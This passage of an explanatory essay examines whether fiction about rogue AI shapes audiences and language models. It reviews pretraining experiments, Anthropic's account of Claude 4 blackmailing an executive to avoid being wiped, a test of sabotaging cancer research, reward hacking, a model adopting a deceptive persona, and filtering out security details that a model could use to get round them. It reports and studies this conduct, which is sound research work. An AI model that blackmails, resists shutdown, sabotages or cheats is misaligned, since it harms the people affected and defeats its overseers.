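They also argue that distant machine uprisings draw attention away from nearer problems, which is harder to reconcile with Hoes and Gilardi's experiments. Both could be partly right, since someone asked to imagine the worst may talk only about a robot war, then pick biased software from a list as the greater worry. The experiments are better evidence of what concerns people, because they are much larger and compare randomly chosen groups, while the interviews are better evidence of what comes to mind without a list.

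### What a decisive study would need

None of these studies isolates the effect of plots in which a machine escapes or gains resources. Cave and colleagues asked about powerful computers, and Carpenter about weapons that might be perfectly obedient. A viewer could be frightened by a robot's red eyes without thinking about how it gained control of a factory. It is therefore unknown whether a novel like *Avogadro Corp*, where the machine obtains servers by forging emails, makes readers more alert to that kind of behaviour, or whether *The Terminator* makes viewers less alert to it by leading them to expect a metal skeleton.

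A better experiment would use four versions of the same film. In the first, the machine would obey. In the second, it would disobey and the staff would switch it off. In the third, it would escape by copying itself to other computers. In the fourth, it would stay where it was but earn money and order hardware. All four would have the same actors, music and amount of violence, so any difference in the audience's answers would probably come from the plot. The researchers would then need to repeat the experiment with a different story, in case the result depended on an especially likable robot.

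They would also need many more people than Appel and colleagues had. A common rule of thumb is that each of two groups needs about 16/*d*² people to give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference between them. Here *d* is the difference between the groups' average answers divided by the typical spread of answers. With 28 people in a group, *d* has to be about 0.75, which is a very large effect for a single film. A more believable effect of 0.2 requires 400 people in each group, or 1,600 for the four versions. That would be expensive, but pollsters often interview at least that many people for a national survey.

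Researchers should ask specific questions, such as how likely a real system is to resist being switched off or to acquire computing power without permission, how worried people are about it, and what they think governments should do. "Do you support AI?" is too vague to show whether someone has learned anything from a plot about escape. Participants could also describe a good and a bad future, and assistants who didn't know which version each person had seen could score the descriptions for detail. Asking again after several months would show whether any effects lasted.

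The researchers would also have to find out what people had heard in the news. All the audience studies described here use data from before the break-ins of 2026. Someone who now says that an AI might escape from a test could be thinking of Skynet, the agents that entered Hugging Face, or an article that compared the two.

Even this experiment would measure only the effect of one more film. Most people in Britain or the United States already know the basic plot, so researchers can't find a comparison group unfamiliar with it. If decades of such stories have shaped what nearly everyone expects of machines, a study that compares heavy viewers with light ones, or one film with another, could easily find no difference.

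## What the stories do to AI models that read them

The effect of stories is easier to test on AI models than on film audiences, because researchers can control what a model reads. They can train a language model on text that barely mentions Skynet, or add millions of invented documents to its training text, and see what changes. The results so far are mixed.

### How reading could become behaviour

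A language model begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict very large amounts of text. That text includes plot summaries of *Colossus* and arguments about *The Terminator*. Learning that fictional computers usually resist being switched off helps the model predict the next line of a scene in which engineers are about to switch one off. In a later stage called post-training, developers train the model to answer people as a helpful assistant. If the model then faces a situation unlike anything in post-training, it may fall back on what AIs usually do in similar scenes in its pretraining text.

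Self-fulfilling misalignment is the hypothesis that training models on text describing badly behaved AI makes them behave badly. Alexander Turner, who with colleagues proved the 2021 theorem about keeping options open, named it in a March 2025 essay. In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, he still called it "pretty hypothetical", but thought the mechanism was probably real.

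Models can apply descriptions they have read to themselves. Transformer recounts an experiment in which researchers trained a model on text stating, among other things, that a company called Latent AI makes a chatbot called Pangolin and that Pangolin answers in German. When they told the model that it was Latent's AI, it answered in German. Something similar happened by accident during the training of Claude 4, a commercial model. It sometimes took on the character of a deceptive AI from transcripts that Anthropic had published as research, and the company had to train this out. The transcripts came from a safety experiment, so this is evidence that models pick up behaviour from what they read, but not that they pick it up from novels.

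Frightening stories should matter less in scenes that post-training covers well. Suppose that after pretraining a model is equally likely to play a good or a bad AI in some scene, and that reading many frightening stories would change the odds of good behaviour to 1 to 4. Post-training that covers the scene well might multiply those odds by 1,000. The model would then behave badly about 0.1 per cent of the time without the stories and 0.4 per cent with them. If post-training hardly covers the scene and only doubles the odds, the model would behave badly a third of the time without the stories and two-thirds of the time with them.

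### Models with different reading

Tice, Radmard and colleagues ran the first controlled test of the hypothesis in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). They trained each model from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The models had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is tiny by current standards.

The researchers trained four models on different mixes of text. The first mix was ordinary web text, and the second was the same kind of text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two were ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of synthetic documents, written by other language models, in which AIs faced a difficult choice. The AIs behaved badly in one set of documents and well in the other. The documents took the form of research papers, news articles, lectures, science-fiction passages and film plot summaries.

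The test had 4,174 questions, each offering a good action and a bad one. The bad action usually served an instrumental goal, such as avoiding shutdown. One question, based on Agent-4 in *AI 2027*, put the model in charge of designing its own successor, which it could make loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to its own. The synthetic documents described situations similar to those in 2,671 of the questions, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. The team wrote no documents for the other 1,503, to see whether any effect would spread to them.

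The table gives the percentage of bad choices. For the last two columns, the researchers first gave every model the same post-training and told it to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The last two rows show extra models trained on the synthetic documents only at the end of pretraining.

| Training text | Matching questions | Held-out questions | Matching, after post-training | Held-out, after post-training |
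|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
| Bad examples added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Good examples added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Bad examples added at the end | 74% | 68% | 43% | 38% |
| Good examples added at the end | 1% | 1% | 9% | 9% |

The good examples had by far the biggest effect of the four main mixes, and the effect carried over to the held-out questions. The bad examples raised the rate of bad choices from 45 to 51 per cent on the matching questions and did not raise it on the held-out questions. A model that guessed would choose badly half the time, so both rates are close to chance.

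Post-training then reversed the result for the bad examples. The model that had read them throughout ended up at 21 per cent, well below the 34 per cent of the model that had read ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing bad behaviour early may make it easier for post-training to target. But when they added the bad examples only at the end, using about a tenth as many tokens, the model was at 74 per cent before post-training and still at 43 per cent afterwards, worse than the model that had read ordinary text.

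### How much of this is about fiction

The filter removed much more than stories. It discarded any document that mentioned HAL 9000 or Skynet, but also any that mentioned OpenAI, a safety research group or a technical term such as "large language models", or that combined a word like "robot" with a word like "dangerous". It flagged about 9 per cent of the pretraining text, including a news report on a Pentagon ethics discussion in Pittsburgh that began with a robot for finding land mines. The drop from 45 to 31 per cent could come from losing the fiction, the safety research, the news, or all of them.

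The same team tested stories separately, but only stories about good AIs. One collection was rewritten public-domain fiction, in which Huckleberry Finn, for instance, gained a happy and steadfast AI companion. The other had 28,872 stories about a virtuous being identified only by a special symbol. Both did much worse than the documents about specific dilemmas, although the second helped somewhat when the researchers told the model that it was the being in the stories.

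Tice and colleagues offer two explanations. First, much of a story describes scenery and other characters, while the synthetic documents were dense with AI behaviour. Second, the synthetic documents resembled the test questions. Both explanations should apply to frightening fiction too. Most of a novel like *The Adolescence of P-1* is about Greg, Linda and the computer industry of the 1970s, so it may be an inefficient way to teach a model to misbehave. Nobody has tested this with a mix made only of stories about bad AIs.

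The experiment has other limits. Choosing between two written actions is much easier than carrying one out, and the models were too weak to work as agents. The team could afford only one training run for each mix, at about $35,000 each, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences. Their post-training was also simpler than a large company's, and its safety examples dealt mostly with people misusing AI. OLMo 2, an open model of similar size with its own post-training, was not trained on the good examples, but when told to be helpful, honest and harmless, it chose badly on only 8 per cent of the matching questions, about as good a result as that of the model trained on them.

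The good examples also didn't protect a model against bad training later. When the researchers trained the four main models on harmful medical, financial or sports advice, all of them began to give alarming answers on unrelated subjects.

### Anthropic's explanation of the blackmail

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, looked for the cause of the blackmail at the fictional company Summit Bridge. They began with three hypotheses. Anthropic's training in being helpful, honest and harmless might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour. Anthropic's other training, such as that meant to improve the model's abilities, might have had a bad side effect. Or the safety training might have had gaps, so that the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

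They concluded that the third was largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools, whereas at Summit Bridge it had to act as an agent. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter public version, adds that when researchers ran a scaled-down version of the post-training on a smaller model, its misbehaviour fell only slightly and then levelled off.

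In a test where an AI could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario was not called Claude, though it still misbehaved fairly often under its own name. Kutasov and colleagues think the model takes such a prompt as "the beginning of a dramatic story" and partly drops the character that safety training gave it. They think it most likely learned from science fiction what to expect of AIs in such stories.

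To change those expectations, Anthropic's researchers had a model write stories about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have. The stories were clearly fictional and were not about blackmail. Training on 14 million tokens of them, followed by general chat training, significantly reduced misbehaviour on the company's tests. A larger collection, which combined stories with documents about the constitution, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, though that fall was not due to the stories alone. In separate comparisons, adding about 12,000 stories to the documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of between 1.3 and 3. Many of these stories showed an AI handling a difficult conversation well.

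The most efficient remedy used conversations about ethical dilemmas instead of stories. The researchers first trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 scenarios much like the tests, in which the AI always resisted temptation. This only reduced its average misbehaviour across three tests from 22 to 15 per cent. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. The researchers then got the same improvement from 3 million tokens of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice. This is good evidence of a gap in the safety training, since a fairly small amount of the right material filled it.

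### From a gap in training to a headline

The news coverage in May 2026 was mostly about Anthropic's explanation for the blackmail. In its post on X announcing the research, Anthropic wrote that it believed the original source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Palat reports in *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* that the company added that its post-training at the time was making the behaviour neither worse nor better.

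Headline writers focused on the first half. On 11 May, Euronews published Leistner's *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*, and The Next Web published *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026). Felton's *Anthropic Thinks Their Chatbot Chooses Evil* (2026), whose full headline gives science fiction as the reason, appeared the same day. Ars Technica published *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) two days later.

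The journalists didn't make this up. The technical post does say that science fiction is the most likely source of the model's expectations, but only in passing and without an experiment to support it. Anthropic's public version doesn't mention science fiction as the cause, and "internet text" also covers news, forum arguments and Anthropic's own published safety research. The headlines left out the main finding, which was that the company had trained an agent with safety lessons meant for a chatbot.

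Futurism's *Blame Game* accused Anthropic of blaming the internet. That is a fair criticism of the post on X, but less fair of the research, in which the company acknowledges its own omission. The two explanations are also compatible, since a gap in safety training would explain why nothing stopped the blackmail, and the pretraining text might explain where the idea came from.

### Why the cure doesn't identify the cause

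In *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition*, Simon Lermen objects that the research is only vaguely related to the claim posted on X. ("Hyperstition" here means the idea that writing about bad AI helps to bring it about.) The objection seems right, because stories about kind AIs could reduce blackmail whatever caused it. A road-safety course may likewise slow down a driver whether he learned to speed from films or from his father.

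The behavior may instead come from fiction and news about people. The internet has many stories about employees who learn a boss's secret just before the boss fires them, and the Summit Bridge emails include both the affair and the deadline. A model could have taken the role of the employee without having read about HAL. It could also have worked out from its instructions that it could not serve American interests if Kyle Johnson wiped it. Kutasov and colleagues quote one example in which the model gives this reason. This is Omohundro's argument about the chess robot, and a model might reach it by reasoning, by remembering an essay about it, or both.

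The results with good stories show that changing what a model has read about AI can change how it acts in a scene the stories never mention, which would be surprising if pretraining text had no influence. They make the science-fiction explanation more believable, but they support the rival explanation based on human blackmailers about as much.

A direct test would need at least three models with the same post-training. The first would be trained on everything, the second on everything except fiction about dangerous AI, and the third on everything except text about human blackmail. If the second were the only one that didn't blackmail people, Anthropic's claim would look strong. But models cheap enough to train several times, like those of Tice and colleagues, are too weak to take the Summit Bridge test properly, and models that can take it cost far more to train from scratch.

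### Attempts to repeat the effect

The closest thing to a direct test on a stronger model is OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, two months before the headlines. Researchers started with a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's 2025 reasoning models. They trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' good documents, another on the same number of bad ones, and a third on neither. They then trained all three to reason about mathematics and code, without any safety training.

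On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps than between the small models. In realistic chats, that order mostly disappeared. The copy that had read about bad AIs usually did about as well as the one that had read about good AIs, and it did better on one test of concern for human welfare. When the three copies worked as agents, their average results were indistinguishable.

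In the blackmail test, the copy with good documents did best, but the copy with bad documents also did better than the one with neither. Reading about misbehaving AIs therefore made the model less likely to blackmail someone in this test. OpenAI suggests that either kind of document may make AI misbehaviour a more prominent subject to the model, which could help it learn good behaviour later. This explanation is only a guess, and the documents were more like case studies than novels. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the simple view that models copy the villains they read about.

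In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents explaining the rules they were supposed to follow, then on examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on identical examples could end up with different values, depending on the documents. The method also substantially reduced agentic misalignment.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues then looked for the point where such effects break down, in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026). In their main experiment, a model of roughly 100 billion parameters read 190 million tokens about a fictional charter for assigning crews to trading voyages. It then practised on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and making the most money led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, it followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. The researchers repeated the training but changed 164 of the examples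 (2 per cent) so that the two conflicted and the most profitable choice was the one taken. The model then followed the charter 13 per cent of the time, although it still endorsed the charter in conversation as warmly as before.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a similar split between words and behaviour. They gave a model documents that presented reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating) as acceptable, hoping that if the model later learned to cheat, it would not conclude that it was a bad character in general. The model did speak well of reward hacking, but it still became broadly misaligned once it had learned to cheat. They conclude that documents can readily create new associations but don't reliably override old ones. If so, new stories about friendly AIs may not easily displace what a model has absorbed from decades of stories about unfriendly ones.

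These results don't exactly contradict Anthropic's, where the benefit of the documents lasted through further training, because that training encouraged the same behavior as the documents. Baines and colleagues also found that documents help when later training agrees with them and covers everything it should, and they acknowledge that companies may have better methods than the published ones. But in their experiments, a very small amount of training in the opposite direction was enough to override what a model had read. This matters because real training sometimes rewards cheating, as OpenAI's did before the Hugging Face break-in.

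### Filter, add or leave alone

Novelists probably don't need to worry that their books will corrupt future models. A novel of 100,000 words is about 130,000 tokens. Tice and colleagues added 5 billion tokens of bad examples to the main stage of pretraining, equal to roughly 38,000 such novels. This produced a six-point rise, which post-training more than reversed. Commercial models are trained on far more text than theirs, so one more book would matter even less. A famous plot has more influence than this suggests because people keep retelling it, but stories like Skynet's are already far too widespread to undo.

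Developers have more influence, since they decide what a model reads and when. The evidence for filtering out problem text is modest. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, filtering's advantage shrank from 14 points to six after post-training, and filtering made little difference once they had added good examples. Transformer reports that filtering works only if it catches roughly 90 per cent of the problem text. Developers could instead label some stories as bad and train the model to recognise the type, which might also cover unlabelled stories.

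The case for filtering technical text is stronger than the case for filtering fiction. Alek Westover of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that a model that has never read about a company's security measures would have to work out for itself how to get around them, and would be more likely to make a mistake that people notice. Filtering out descriptions of those measures would not require removing fiction such as *2001*.

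Adding good examples has more support, and Anthropic has used its own versions of this method on every Claude model since Opus 4.5. The *AI 2027* team has suggested giving an AI a million stories about AIs that cooperate with people, and one organisation received $5,000 to explore an AI fiction publishing house. On present evidence, the money would be better spent on essays and case studies about hard decisions than on a million adventure stories. Developers can also train behaviour directly. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports that rewarding models for beneficial traits in realistic situations improved their results on dozens of tests, including in areas they had not been trained on.

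A science-fiction writer who commented on Transformer's article thought that changing the stories would miss the point, because a sufficiently intelligent AI would work out the argument from instrumental goals without having read any fiction. This objection is probably stronger for future systems than for Claude 4, whose blackmail Anthropic reduced with fairly little effort. The objection is also a reason not to keep the subject from models altogether. Tice and colleagues' good documents often describe an AI that considers the harmful action and decides against it, so a filter that removed every mention of an AI tempted to misbehave would also remove the most useful examples.
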